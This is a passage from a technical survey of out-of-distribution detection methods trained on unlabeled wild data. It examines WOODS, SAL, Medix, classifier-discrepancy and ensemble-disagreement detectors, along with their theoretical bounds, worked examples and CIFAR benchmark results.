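The reduction also works for the sigmoid loss. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, an input's acceptance loss is one minus its rejection loss, so the earlier counting argument still holds with mean losses in place of the shares accepted and rejected.

Proposition 3.1 of Katz-Samuels and colleagues builds on this identity. Let *opt* be the lowest mean acceptance loss on pure OOD data that any network in the set can reach within both limits. Take the network that solves the training problem on n ID inputs and m wild inputs, with the limits relaxed slightly to allow for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

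- mean OOD acceptance loss ≤ opt + c₁(ε_n + ε_m)/π,
- mean ID rejection loss ≤ α + c₂ε_n,
- mean classification loss ≤ κ + c₃ε_n,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants and ε_k = √(2 ln(6/δ)/k) + 2R_k. In words, a network trained on contaminated data does nearly as well as one trained on pure outliers, and nearly respects both limits, provided that the ε terms are small compared with π. Only the first bound contains π. A small share of outliers makes the detector miss more of them, but doesn't loosen the guarantees on ID data.

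R_k is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the set of networks can fit noise. Each of k inputs gets a random label of +1 or −1, and R_k is the best agreement any network in the set achieves with those labels, averaged over many random labelings. If the set has limited flexibility, R_k shrinks as k grows.

The proof also assumes, much as Blanchard and colleagues do, that some network achieves *opt* with its ID rejection loss exactly at α. This assumption is mild for the energy detector. If the best network's ID rejection loss were below α, lowering all its raw outputs by the same suitable amount would raise every energy and bring that loss up to α. The OOD acceptance loss would fall, and the class probabilities would not change.

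The proposition covers only two classes (K = 2), whereas the experiments have 10 and 100. This restriction matters little, because the bounds on the detector do not use the number of classes. The complexity term R_k is a more serious problem. The bound is useful only if R_k shrinks fast enough as the number of samples grows, and it does not shrink for a network that can fit random labels. Weight decay and starting from a pretrained network may limit what the network can fit in practice, but the proposition includes neither.

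Even with R_k at zero, the bound is weak at the benchmark's scale. For n = m = 25,000 and δ = 0.05, each ε is about 0.02. Dividing the sum by π = 0.1 and multiplying by the unspecified constant c₁ gives 0.39c₁, for a loss that cannot exceed 1. If c₁ were 1, reducing this to 0.05 would take about 1.5 million ID inputs and as many wild ones. The proposition shows that training on the mixture has the right objective, but evidence that WOODS achieves it has to come from experiments.

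### Results on CIFAR

In the main comparison, which uses the stationary setting with π = 0.1, every method that trains on wild data uses the same mixture. The table shows FPR95 on CIFAR-100 for three of the five test collections, the average over all five, and classification accuracy on ID images. WOODS-alt is a second version of WOODS with a separate detector, described below.

| Method | SVHN | Textures | Places365 | Average of five | ID accuracy |
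|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (ID data only) | 57.5% | 39.4% | 88.8% | 59.63% | 75.96% |
| Energy training | 1.5% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 19.72% | 73.46% |
| Outlier exposure | 1.6% | 27.9% | 60.2% | 18.89% | 71.65% |
| WOODS | 0.5% | 17.9% | 37.9% | 11.53% | 74.79% |
| WOODS-alt | 0.1% | 9.1% | 29.6% | 7.80% | 75.22% |

The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the known classes, had the lowest average error among the paper's methods that use only ID data. Even naive training on the mixture cuts that error by two thirds. Adding the constraints lowers the average from about 19% to 11.5%. WOODS also loses less accuracy relative to the original classifier, 1.2 points compared with 4.3 for outlier exposure. Katz-Samuels and colleagues repeated each wild-data experiment with five random seeds, and the standard errors of the WOODS and outlier-exposure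 averages are below half a point.

Nearly nine tenths of the gain over outlier exposure comes from Textures and Places365. On the other three collections, all the wild-data methods have an FPR95 below 4%. House numbers are so unlike CIFAR photographs that a network can pick them out of a contaminated batch with almost any loss. Places365 scenes are harder, and WOODS still accepts 37.9% of them as in-distribution.

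The comparison with energy training comes closest to testing the constraints, because energy training uses the same score and data but a fixed penalty weight. The loss also differs, though, and that may matter as much. Energy training penalizes supposed outliers by the square of the distance by which their energy falls short of a margin. On a contaminated batch, the penalty is therefore largest for the most familiar images, which training should leave alone. The gradient of the sigmoid loss in WOODS is largest for inputs near the threshold and almost zero for an image at an energy of −11 when w = 1. The comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the adaptive weights.

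On CIFAR-10, the methods ranked in a similar order, but the margins were smaller. The average FPR95 was 3.77% for WOODS and 2.76% for WOODS-alt, compared with 7.38% for outlier exposure and 8.52% for energy training. The best ID-only method, CSI, which trains the network with self-supervision, scored 17.36%. WOODS also matched the original classifier's accuracy of 94.84%.

All these runs chose their settings with the help of known outliers.

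### WOODS-alt

WOODS-alt computes its score with a small extra network attached to the classifier's last layer of internal features, rather than using the classifier's outputs. The network has one hidden layer of 300 neurons and a single output g(x), which is positive for inputs classified as OOD. The same augmented Lagrangian algorithm trains it, with the hinge loss replacing the sigmoid. The problem is to minimize the mean of max(1 − g, 0) over wild inputs while keeping the mean of max(1 + g, 0) over ID inputs at or below α.

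The hinge loss makes the limit stricter. Each rejected ID input has a loss above 1, so if the mean loss on ID inputs is at most α, the share rejected is below α, whereas the sigmoid only keeps it below 2α. But the two hinge losses add up to a constant only when g is between −1 and 1. Outside that range the identity behind Proposition 3.1 no longer holds, so the guarantee does not apply to the hinge version, which has the better FPR95.

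The separate detector probably does better because it can use any feature that distinguishes the wild data from the ID data, whereas the energy also has to support classification. But the advantage is specific to the strict threshold. Average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 97.43% for WOODS-alt and 97.45% for WOODS, and on Places365 the energy version was slightly ahead, at 91.22% against 90.60%.

WOODS-alt's freedom also means that it would do no better than guessing without outliers to learn from, while the energy score works to some extent before any further training. Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore expect WOODS to be the better choice when later outliers differ from those in the wild data, and say that some of their experiments supported this.

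Results labeled "WOODS" in later papers may come from either version. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Du and colleagues, the "WOODS" row contains the figures for WOODS-alt, including the 7.80% average and the 75.22% accuracy. Their reported improvement of 5.92 points is therefore over the stronger version, and it would be 9.65 points over the energy version. Abbas and colleagues list "WOODS" at 6.74% on CIFAR-100 and 3.40% on CIFAR-10. These figures match neither version, which is unsurprising since π was 0.5, and readers can't tell from them which version was run.

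### Unstable training on apple leaves

The penalty weight β can only increase, so it can grow without bound if the network keeps violating a limit. At γ = 1.5, ten violations in a row multiply β by 58. Shah had this problem when applying WOODS to the apple-leaf classifier, with 8,527 labeled training images and a wild set of 1,505 leaf photographs and 1,600 ImageNet-O images. With α = 0.05 and a step size of 0.1 for the multipliers, the β for the ID limit rose past 20. Validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ID images rose from −8 toward 0.

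Shah attributes the collapse to multipliers that overshot at each violation and made β grow further, until the wild-data loss dominated. The last step is puzzling because, in the published algorithm, this β strengthens the limit that protects ID inputs, so a larger value should lower their energies. Overshooting gradient steps could still have caused the collapse, as could a difference between Shah's code and the original. Training became stable after Shah capped β at 5, loosened α to 0.1 and cut the multiplier step to 0.001, a hundredth of the smallest value that Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried.

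The resulting detector was mediocre. The table gives AUROC on three kinds of image absent from training, and the balanced accuracy on leaves. The methods that use outliers all had the same 1,600 ImageNet-O images, but only WOODS had them without labels identifying them as outliers.

| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes/no outputs | none | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 94.2% |
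| WOODS | unlabeled, about half the wild set | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 91.6% |
| Outlier exposure | labeled | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 93.6% |
| Energy training | labeled | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 92.3% |

As expected, labeled outliers work better than the same outliers unlabeled. The first row is a bigger problem for WOODS, because a method trained with no outliers and no constraints came close to it on cars and textures and beat it on flowers. For this method, Shah replaced the softmax with five independent outputs, each estimating whether the leaf belongs to one class, so that all five can be low at once. However, Shah ran only small searches for good settings, on a single Apple M2 GPU, which may have put WOODS at a disadvantage because it has more settings to tune than any other method in the comparison.

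## Filtering candidate outliers by their gradients: SAL

SAL ("Separate And Learn") removes most of the ID inputs from the wild data before training a detector, whereas WOODS trains a network to reject all wild inputs and relies on constraints to protect the ID ones. Du and colleagues compute how training on each wild input would change the classifier, and keep as candidate outliers the inputs whose effect is unusually large in one particular direction. A detector then learns to separate these candidates from the labeled ID data, much as it would with a curated outlier set.

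### The filter, step by step

The gradient of the loss on an input is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the network. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves the weights the opposite way, so an input with a long gradient has a large effect on the network. The filter has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary K-class classifier on the labeled ID data.
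2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss for every labeled ID input and take the average. This is the reference gradient.
3. Compute the gradient for every wild input. The loss needs a label, which wild inputs lack, so SAL uses the class that the classifier predicts. Subtract the reference gradient to get a difference vector d_i for each wild input i.
4. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, that maximizes the sum of (d_i · v)² over all wild inputs. This v is the top singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the difference vectors.
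5. Give each wild input the filtering score τ_i = (d_i · v)² and keep the inputs with a score above a threshold T.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing T so that a high share of the labeled ID inputs, such as 95%, score below it. The filter therefore requires neither π nor any known outliers. However, about 5% of the ID inputs in the wild data will also score above T and be kept as candidate outliers. With 10,000 wild inputs and π = 0.1, the candidates would include about 450 ID inputs and at most 1,000 OOD ones.

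SAL uses the gradient for only one layer's weights, apparently those that connect the network's last internal features to its class outputs. Du and colleagues base this choice on work by Huang, Geng and Li (2021), whose paper *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* introduced GradNorm, a detector that scores inputs by the length of a gradient. For a classifier of photographs in 1,000 classes, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 54.7% with the last layer's weights and 69.4% with all the weights. Using one layer also saves computation. The CIFAR-100 network has 128 final features and 100 classes, so each gradient has 12,800 numbers instead of millions.

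### An example with two weights

Suppose the orchard's classifier has only two weights and a reference gradient of (0.1, 0.2). The wild data are six photographs, four of leaves and two of blossom. All the numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Gradient | Difference vector d | d · v | Score τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leaf | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| B, leaf | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.0, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
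| C, leaf that is hard to classify | (−1.1, 1.8) | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| D, leaf | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.4, −0.3) | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| E, blossom | (2.7, 3.4) | (2.6, 3.2) | 4.0 | 16.00 |
| F, blossom | (2.9, −0.2) | (2.8, −0.4) | 2.0 | 4.00 |

To find v, add up three things over the six difference vectors: the squares of the first coordinates (16.45), the squares of the second (13.30), and the products of the two (5.40). These sums form the matrix

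[16.45  5.40]
[ 5.40  13.30]

and v is its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, meaning the direction that the matrix stretches most without turning. Here v = (0.8, 0.6), since multiplying the matrix by (0.8, 0.6) gives (16.4, 12.3), which is 20.5 times (0.8, 0.6). The squared projections add up to 20.5 along v, and to only 9.25 along the direction at right angles to it.

The score of photograph E is (2.6 × 0.8 + 3.2 × 0.6)² = 4² = 16. If 95% of the labeled leaf photographs score below 1, then T = 1 and the candidate outliers are E and F.

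A photograph can have a long difference vector and still have a low τ. Photograph C's difference vector has length 2, four times the length of the other leaves' vectors, but it is at right angles to v, so its score is zero. An outlier whose difference vector pointed in that direction would also score zero, and the filter would miss it.

SAL finds a direction v whether or not the wild data contain outliers, so the filter is useful only if outliers determine v. Without E and F, for example, v would be (−0.6, 0.8), the direction of C, and the hard leaf would have the highest score, at 4.

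### Why outliers should determine the direction

The main reason to expect this is that the classifier's training has already reduced the loss on ID inputs, which usually makes their gradients short. Nothing has done the same for OOD inputs. The calculus of the softmax function makes this more precise for the last layer. If h is the list of internal features and p the probability of the predicted class, the absolute values in the gradient add up to

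(sum of the absolute values of h) × 2(1 − p).

The second factor is 0.04 for a prediction made with 98% confidence and 1 for one made with 50% confidence, so with equal features, the uncertain input's gradient is 25 times as long. Because v maximizes the sum of squared projections, an outlier whose projection is five times as long as a typical ID input's adds 25 times as much to that sum. Outliers can therefore determine v even when ID inputs outnumber them nine to one.

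Because v is a single direction, the outliers' gradients must point in similar directions as well as be long. If they were scattered over thousands of directions, no v could capture many of them. Du and colleagues picture these gradients as a distant cluster at a small angle to v. They also prove that, given certain assumptions, enough data and a large enough model, the average projection of OOD gradients stays above a positive bound while that of ID gradients is close to zero.

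They also tested the filter on simulated points in a plane. The known classes were three round clusters, and the wild data contained 9,000 ID points and 1,000 outliers. In one version the outliers surrounded the clusters, and in the other they formed a separate cluster to one side. The error rate for ID points among the candidates was 8.4% in the first version and 6.4% in the second, so the filter can find outliers even when they surround the ID data.

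Other measurements give reasons for doubt. Huang and colleagues compared the lengths of last-layer gradients computed with predicted labels, as in SAL. ID inputs had shorter gradients than OOD inputs, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. One likely cause is that the gradient's length is a product of two factors, one of which tends to be larger for ID inputs and the other smaller. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) showed this for a closely related score, where ID inputs tend to have larger features, which increase the first factor, but more confident predictions, which reduce the second.

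Igoe and colleagues also question whether gradients are needed. They compared scores on six pairings of three small image datasets. The best gradient score had a mean AUROC of 0.926, while a formula that used only the class probabilities had 0.935. The difference is small compared with the variation between pairings, but the result suggests that a gradient's length adds little information to the classifier's confidence. SAL may have an advantage because it also uses a direction learned from the wild data, which none of the compared scores did.

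The argument also fails when the classifier is confident about outliers. Shah's apple-leaf network was usually more confident about a flower than about a leaf. If their features are of similar size, the flowers would tend to have shorter gradients, so there would be little reason to expect them to determine v.

### One direction per class

Du and colleagues describe a per-class version of the filter. It computes a reference gradient for each known class from that class's ID inputs. It then groups the wild inputs by predicted class and finds a separate v for each group.

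The structure of the last layer makes this a natural choice. The largest entries in an input's gradient are usually those for the weights of its predicted class, so images predicted as "oak" and images predicted as "trout" have gradients concentrated in different coordinates. A single v has to be a compromise between them. The disadvantage is that fewer outliers contribute to each direction. If the wild data contained 25,000 ID images and π were 0.1, there would be about 2,800 outliers, or an average of 28 for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

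### Training the detector on the candidates

The second stage starts from the trained classifier and adds one linear layer, which turns the last internal features into a single number g(x). Positive values mean ID and negative values mean OOD, the reverse of the convention in WOODS-alt. Training minimizes

classification loss + 10 × (mean of σ(−g) over ID inputs + mean of σ(g) over candidates),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The ID inputs and the candidates each have their own mean, so they count equally however few candidates there are. Du and colleagues fine-tune for 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Afterward, the detector needs no gradients or singular vectors. It computes g(x) in a single pass through the network.

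Unlike WOODS, SAL has no explicit limit on ID errors during training. The filter has already removed most of the ID images that such a limit would protect.

The candidates still include ID images, but the share of OOD images is much higher than in the wild data. On CIFAR-100 with Textures as the outliers and π = 0.1, the filter missed 30% of the OOD images and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID ones. From 10,000 wild images, it would select 700 OOD images and about 330 ID images, raising the OOD share from 10% to about 68%. If the filter's mistakes were random, this would again be the ID-versus-wild problem of Blanchard and colleagues, with π at 0.68 instead of 0.1.

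However, the mistakes are probably not random. The ID images that pass are likely to be hard to classify, so the detector may learn to reject hard images of known classes. The outliers that the filter misses are likely to be ones that the classifier labels with high confidence, and the detector has to recognize these from their resemblance to the outliers it was trained on. It evidently could do this on Textures, where the finished detector's FPR95 was 5.73% even though the filter had missed 30% of the outliers.

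The filter made fewer errors on CIFAR-10, where it missed 17% of the Textures images and wrongly picked out 1.8% of the ID images. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the predicted labels. A classifier with 100 classes mislabels more of the wild ID images, which makes their gradients less reliable.

### Results on the benchmark

SAL nearly solves the stationary version of the benchmark. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.1. The SAL figures are averages over ten runs, and the WOODS-alt figures come from Katz-Samuels and colleagues.

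| Method | SVHN | LSUN cropped | LSUN resized | Textures | Places365 | Average | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS-alt | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.07% | 9.12% | 29.58% | 7.80% | 75.22% |
| SAL | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 5.73% | 3.53% | 1.88% | 73.71% |

Places365, the hardest dataset for every earlier method trained on wild data, accounts for 88% of the improvement in the average. Average AUROC also rose from 97.43% to 99.51%.

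SAL's classification accuracy on ID images is 1.5 percentage points lower than WOODS-alt's and 2.25 points lower than the original classifier's. Du and colleagues explain that SAL had labels for only 25,000 images, while the methods that use no wild data trained on all 50,000. That could account for the gap with the original classifier. But WOODS-alt's own training also used 25,000 labeled images, so the explanation could account for its higher accuracy only if the network it started from was pretrained on more.

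On CIFAR-10, SAL had an average FPR95 of 0.71% and an ID accuracy of 93.65%. Du and colleagues compare this FPR95 with the 3.77% of the main, energy-based version of WOODS, although WOODS-alt had done better, at 2.76%.

SAL also had a lower average FPR95 than WOODS with two other standard networks on CIFAR-100: 1.61% against 8.32% with ResNet-34, and 5.13% against 11.59% with the smaller ResNet-18. WOODS did better on the resized LSUN images with ResNet-18. SAL's near-perfect score on the main benchmark therefore depends partly on the network.

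### Which parts matter

Besides having a filter, SAL differs from WOODS in its loss, detector and training schedule, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Du and colleagues also ran SAL with one part changed at a time. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.1, and the last column is again the average over the five collections.

| Change to SAL | Textures | Places365 | Average of five |
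|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.73% | 3.53% | 1.88% |
| Wild inputs below T added to the ID training data | 4.71% | 2.62% | 1.72% |
| One direction v for all classes | 5.18% | 3.27% | 1.73% |
| GradNorm score as the filter | 50.39% | 62.07% | 23.84% |
| Filtering score τ used as the detector | 36.38% | 35.94% | 33.58% |
| Random labels for the wild inputs | 54.86% | 77.98% | 57.39% |

A poor filter can do more harm than none, because it discards real outliers and trains the detector to reject the ID images it picked instead. GradNorm, for example, also measures the length of a gradient, but it computes the loss against a target that gives every class equal probability. A confident prediction is far from that target, so ID inputs have the *longer* gradients, and low scores indicate outliers. As a filter, GradNorm worked well for SVHN and the two LSUN collections, where FPR95 stayed at about 5%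 or below, but failed on Textures and Places365. Its average FPR95 was worse than the 18.9% that outlier exposure reached on the same mixture without a filter.

This test doesn't show which difference from GradNorm gives SAL its advantage. SAL uses the predicted class as the target and projects the gradient onto a direction learned from the wild data, whereas GradNorm does neither. Huang and colleagues found that when gradient length is the only signal, the equal-probability target works much better than the predicted class, lowering FPR95 by 48 points on one collection of scenes. This suggests that SAL's advantage comes from the learned direction, though filtering by the length of SAL's own difference vectors would test this more directly.

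The last-layer formula explains why random labels did the most damage. With 100 classes, a random label is wrong 99% of the time, and p in the formula is then the probability of a wrong class. For a confidently classified ID image, that probability is close to zero, so the second factor rises from 0.04 to nearly 2. An uncertain outlier's factor is also close to 2 for most labels, so the difference in length that the filter relies on disappears. The filter can work with incorrect predicted labels, as long as the classifier assigns a reasonably high probability to the labels used for ID images.

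Using τ directly as the detector, without the second stage, raised the average FPR95 from 1.88% to 33.58%. Most of SAL's final accuracy therefore depends on the second stage, in which the network can learn new features from the candidates instead of relying on those it learned for classification. Du and colleagues note that τ alone still beats most methods that use only ID data. This is true on FPR95, where the best of those methods in their comparison was ASH, which prunes the network's internal activations before scoring, at 42.81%. But ASH had the better AUROC, 87.77% against 85.45%. The comparison also favors τ, because its direction v has to come from a mixture that contains outliers, and ID-only methods don't use any.

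The remaining choices made little difference. The run with one direction for all classes kept a separate reference gradient for each class, and its average error was slightly lower than the standard method's. This comparison implies that the headline results come from the class-by-class version. Adding the wild inputs that scored below T to the ID training data also lowered the average error slightly, although it raised the error on SVHN from 0.07% to 1.23%. When Du and colleagues averaged the filtering score over several singular vectors instead of using only the first, FPR95 on Textures rose steadily from 5.73% with one vector to 7.78% with six, which is consistent with most of the outliers' shared signal lying along the first.

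Later methods have mostly changed the filter. Medix, by Abbas and colleagues, keeps the reference gradient, the predicted labels and the detector training, but replaces the singular vector with a procedure based on medians. *LoD* (2025) drops the threshold T and instead sorts the wild inputs into two clusters by their training losses.

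## Other ways to separate the mixture

Medix, by Abbas and colleagues, uses the same gradients as SAL but looks for the wild inputs that pull the typical wild gradient away from the typical ID gradient, rather than searching for a single direction. Other methods filter without gradients, relying on disagreement between classifiers or on which images lie close together.

### Medix: removing what shifts the median

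The filter starts with the same reference gradient and wild gradients as SAL, then repeats four steps:

1. Take the median of the remaining wild gradients separately in each coordinate, and measure the distance from this list of medians to the reference gradient.
2. For each remaining wild input, compute how much that distance would shrink without it.
3. Move the k inputs with the largest reductions to the candidate outliers.
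4. Stop when the largest remaining reduction falls below a tolerance, or after a fixed number of rounds.

A detector then trains on the candidates as in SAL's second stage.

A median resists outliers better than a mean because it is the middle value, so the size of the extreme values doesn't affect it. Suppose one coordinate of the orchard's reference gradient is 0.1. In that coordinate, five wild leaf photographs have the values −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two blossom photographs have 5 and 6. The mean of all seven is 1.64, but the median is 0.2. If the 6 were 600, the mean would be 86.5 and the median would still be 0.2.

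The same property limits the filter. Removing either blossom or the leaf at 0.4 moves the median to 0.15, halving its distance from 0.1. In a single coordinate, removing any input above the median has the same effect, however far above the median it lies. Outliers therefore stand out only if they fall on the wrong side of the median in many coordinates, more consistently than ID inputs do. When outliers are rare, they also barely move the median, so the filter has little to detect.

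Adding four more blossoms, at 6, 7, 7 and 8, makes outliers the majority and raises the median to 5, which no longer describes a typical leaf and is therefore a poor estimate of the ID gradient. The filter can still find the outliers in this example, because its target comes from labeled leaves and stays at 0.1. Removing a blossom moves the median toward that target, to 3.2 or lower, while removing a leaf moves it away from it, to 5.5.

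In practice, each round removes many images at once. Abbas and colleagues chose k from values between 4,000 and 20,000 to maximize detection performance. Their wild sets contain at most 25,000 ID images, so at π = 0.5 a round with k = 20,000 removes at least two fifths of the data. Choosing k is close to choosing how many outliers to expect, so if known outliers guide that choice, the filter indirectly uses information about π.

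### What the two bounds guarantee

Abbas and colleagues prove two bounds for an idealized version of the filter. This version examines every subset of the wild data that is the same size as the ID portion, and keeps the one whose median gradient is closest to the reference. Finding that subset is computationally intractable and requires knowing how many wild inputs are ID. The greedy procedure above approximates this search, but the paper acknowledges that it has no guarantee of its own.

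With m wild inputs, let s = √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). Given enough data and certain assumptions about the gradients, each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- share of ID inputs removed ≤ π/(1 − π) + 2s/(1 − π)²,
- share of OOD inputs kept ≤ (1 − π)/(2π) + 2s/π² + 2d · exp(−(Δ − ε)²/(2σ²)).

Here d is the number of gradient coordinates, Δ measures how far the average OOD gradient is from the reference, ε is the allowed error in the ID median, and σ describes the spread of the OOD gradients. The second bound applies only up to π = 0.5.

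More data shrinks s, but the first term of each bound remains. The table compares these first terms with the expected errors of a filter that keeps the same number of wild inputs at random.

| π | ID removed: first term | ID removed: random filter | OOD kept: first term | OOD kept: random filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
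| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A share can't exceed 1, so the ID bound is trivial at the paper's default of π = 0.5, and the OOD bound is trivial unless π is above 1/3. Even for values of π where both bounds are nontrivial, neither guarantees better results than random selection. This undercuts the paper's claim that the filter has a provably low error rate.

The proofs show why. The ID bound uses only the size of the kept set. Each ID input removed frees a place for one OOD input, so the filter can't remove more ID inputs than there are OOD inputs to replace them. This holds for any filter that keeps the right number of inputs, even the worst one. The OOD bound does use the median. Typical outliers can't fill more than half of the kept set, because its median would then lie too close to theirs. But at π = 0.1, half of the kept set is 4.5 times the number of outliers in the data, so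 the filter could keep all of them without exceeding this limit.

The exponential term is small only when Δ − ε is large relative to σ. With 10,000 coordinates, Δ − ε must be about 5.4 times σ for the term to fall to 0.01.

### Results at π = 0.5

The evidence for Medix is therefore experimental. The table gives the FPR95 that Abbas and colleagues report on CIFAR-100. The first row gives results for a variant that replaces the median filter with one that selects inputs with low softmax confidence, and otherwise trains the same detector.

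| Method | SVHN | Textures | Places365 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-confidence filter | 35.43% | 55.54% | – | – |
| Outlier exposure | 2.86% | 22.86% | 40.21% | 14.26% |
| WOODS | 0.17% | 9.95% | 21.87% | 6.74% |
| Medix | 0.16% | 8.02% | 15.99% | 5.42% |

The five Medix results average 5.03%, which differs from the published mean, so either that mean or one of the results is wrong. On CIFAR-10, Medix has a mean of 0.80%, against 3.40% for WOODS, and the published mean matches the individual results. The comparison does not include SAL. Medix's classification accuracy was slightly lower than that of WOODS, at 73.33% against 73.91% on CIFAR-100 and 93.58% against 94.74% on CIFAR-10.

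The confidence filter did worse than outlier exposure with no filter, as GradNorm did in the tests of SAL, so the median filter itself contributes a lot. Abbas and colleagues also tried a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. With the same number of SVHN images in the wild data, the coordinate-wise median found a much larger share of them. They attribute this to its greater sensitivity to shifts in the data. This fits the earlier example, because a filter of this kind needs a median that outliers can move.

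In a simulation in the paper, the ID data were three round clusters in a plane, and the outliers formed a fourth, more than 35 standard deviations from the nearest ID cluster. Medix found only 87.5% of the outliers, even though distance from the ID clusters would have separated them perfectly.

At a larger scale, Medix did not always beat WOODS. With ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ID data and a ResNet-50 network, both methods had almost no errors on SVHN, but on Textures FPR95 was 7.53% for Medix and 5.43% for WOODS. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, Medix had a much lower FPR95 than WOODS, at 1.36% against 11.93% on Textures and 4.13% against 47.85% on Places365.

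Abbas and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100 in the non-stationary setting, with 300K Random Images as the outliers in the wild data and SVHN as the outliers at test time. FPR95 was 41.29% for Medix and 69.41% for WOODS. AUROC was 87.25% for Medix and 86.76% for WOODS, a difference smaller than the reported error margins. Medix seems to rank inputs better than WOODS near the 95% threshold, but about equally well overall.

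Filtering about 15,000 wild images took 75 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 91 minutes for CIFAR-100 on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor. Memory use stayed below 100 megabytes. The published algorithm recomputes a full median for every possible removal. If the code does the same, the time grows with the square of the number of images, so 50,000 images would take about 11 times as long as 15,000. Sorting each coordinate once per round would avoid most of this work, because removing one value can only move the median to a neighboring position.

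### Two classifiers that disagree

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (Yu and Aizawa, 2019) trains two classifiers to give different outputs, rather than using the gradients of one. The classifiers are two output layers, or heads, on one shared set of features. Both heads first learn to classify labeled ID images. Fine-tuning then alternates between a step on labeled images alone and a step that also trains the heads to give different outputs on unlabeled images.

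Training pushes the two heads apart using entropy, which is high when a head spreads its probability evenly over the classes and zero when it is certain of one. On unlabeled images, training raises the first head's entropy and lowers the second's until the average difference between the two over a batch reaches a margin of 1.2.

Training also pushes the two heads to disagree on unlabeled ID images, but labeled images of the same classes keep the heads' predictions similar. Outliers have no labeled counterparts to do this. The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' class probabilities. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 10% for every class from one head and 100% for a single class from the other scores 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. An ID image on which the heads agree scores close to zero.

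The fixed margin implicitly makes an assumption about π. With 100 classes, the entropy difference for one image is at most the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. If a tenth of the unlabeled images are outliers, they can add at most 0.46 to the average, so the heads have to disagree on ID images to reach the margin of 1.2. Yu and Aizawa's measurements match this. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as the outliers, the average difference on ID images was 0.05 with 9,000 images of each kind and 1.05 with only 1,000 outliers.

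Detection worsened less than one might expect from this. At the best threshold, the two error rates averaged 0.7% with 9,000 outliers, 1.2% with 1,000 and 3.8% with 500. Even 3.8% was lower than the error of the two earlier detectors in the comparison.

However, those detectors had no unlabeled data, and Yu and Aizawa's main results come from testing on the same unlabeled images that the network trained on. They also used 1,000 images from each dataset, marked as ID or OOD, to tune settings and decide when to stop training. Fine-tuning lowered classification accuracy by about 5%, so they suggest keeping the original classifier to predict class labels.

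### An ensemble with several wrong labels

If training stops early, a network can have fit an arbitrary label on new digits but not yet on familiar ones. Țifrea and colleagues use this effect in a detector called an ensemble with regularized disagreement (ERD). They train several networks, each with a different arbitrary label for the whole unlabeled set.

If a single network were trained to label every unlabeled orchard photograph "scab", a prediction of scab could mean either blossom or actual scab. A second network, trained to label the same photographs "rust", makes it possible to tell them apart. Both networks still predict scab for a scab leaf, because they were also trained on the labeled data, but they predict different labels for blossom. The detector's score is the average distance between the networks' class probabilities.

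The stopping time depends only on accuracy on held-out ID images, so ERD needs neither known outliers nor π. The table gives AUROC on the three tasks that split one dataset's classes into ID and OOD halves, again at π = 0.5. The ordinary ensemble used no unlabeled data.

| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Yu and Aizawa's method | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
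| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Yu and Aizawa's heads did worse than the ordinary ensemble on all three tasks, even though their settings were tuned with known outliers. Țifrea and colleagues attribute this to too little disagreement on OOD images. Disagreement on every image would be no better, because the networks would then disagree on ID images too. Early stopping is meant to avoid both problems.

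When new classes resemble the known ones, the labeled data also influence predictions on the new classes, and the networks take longer to fit the arbitrary label. On the CIFAR-10 task, accuracy on held-out in-distribution images began to fall before the networks had fitted the label on all the outliers, so the ensemble agreed on some outliers.

On a benchmark of X-rays and retinal images, ERD raised the average AUROC from 0.85, for the best earlier method, to 0.91. That average includes easy cases, such as images of an entirely different kind. ERD did worse on chest X-rays when the outliers were diseases absent from training. Its AUROC was 0.46 on one collection, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.77 on another.

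Țifrea and colleagues also say that ERD is poorly suited to very rare outliers and real-time decisions. They intend it for uses like a hospital collecting X-rays for a week, fine-tuning the ensemble and sending the suspicious images to specialists. Fine-tuning took about five minutes on two GPUs, so a weekly schedule is realistic.

### Using which images lie close together

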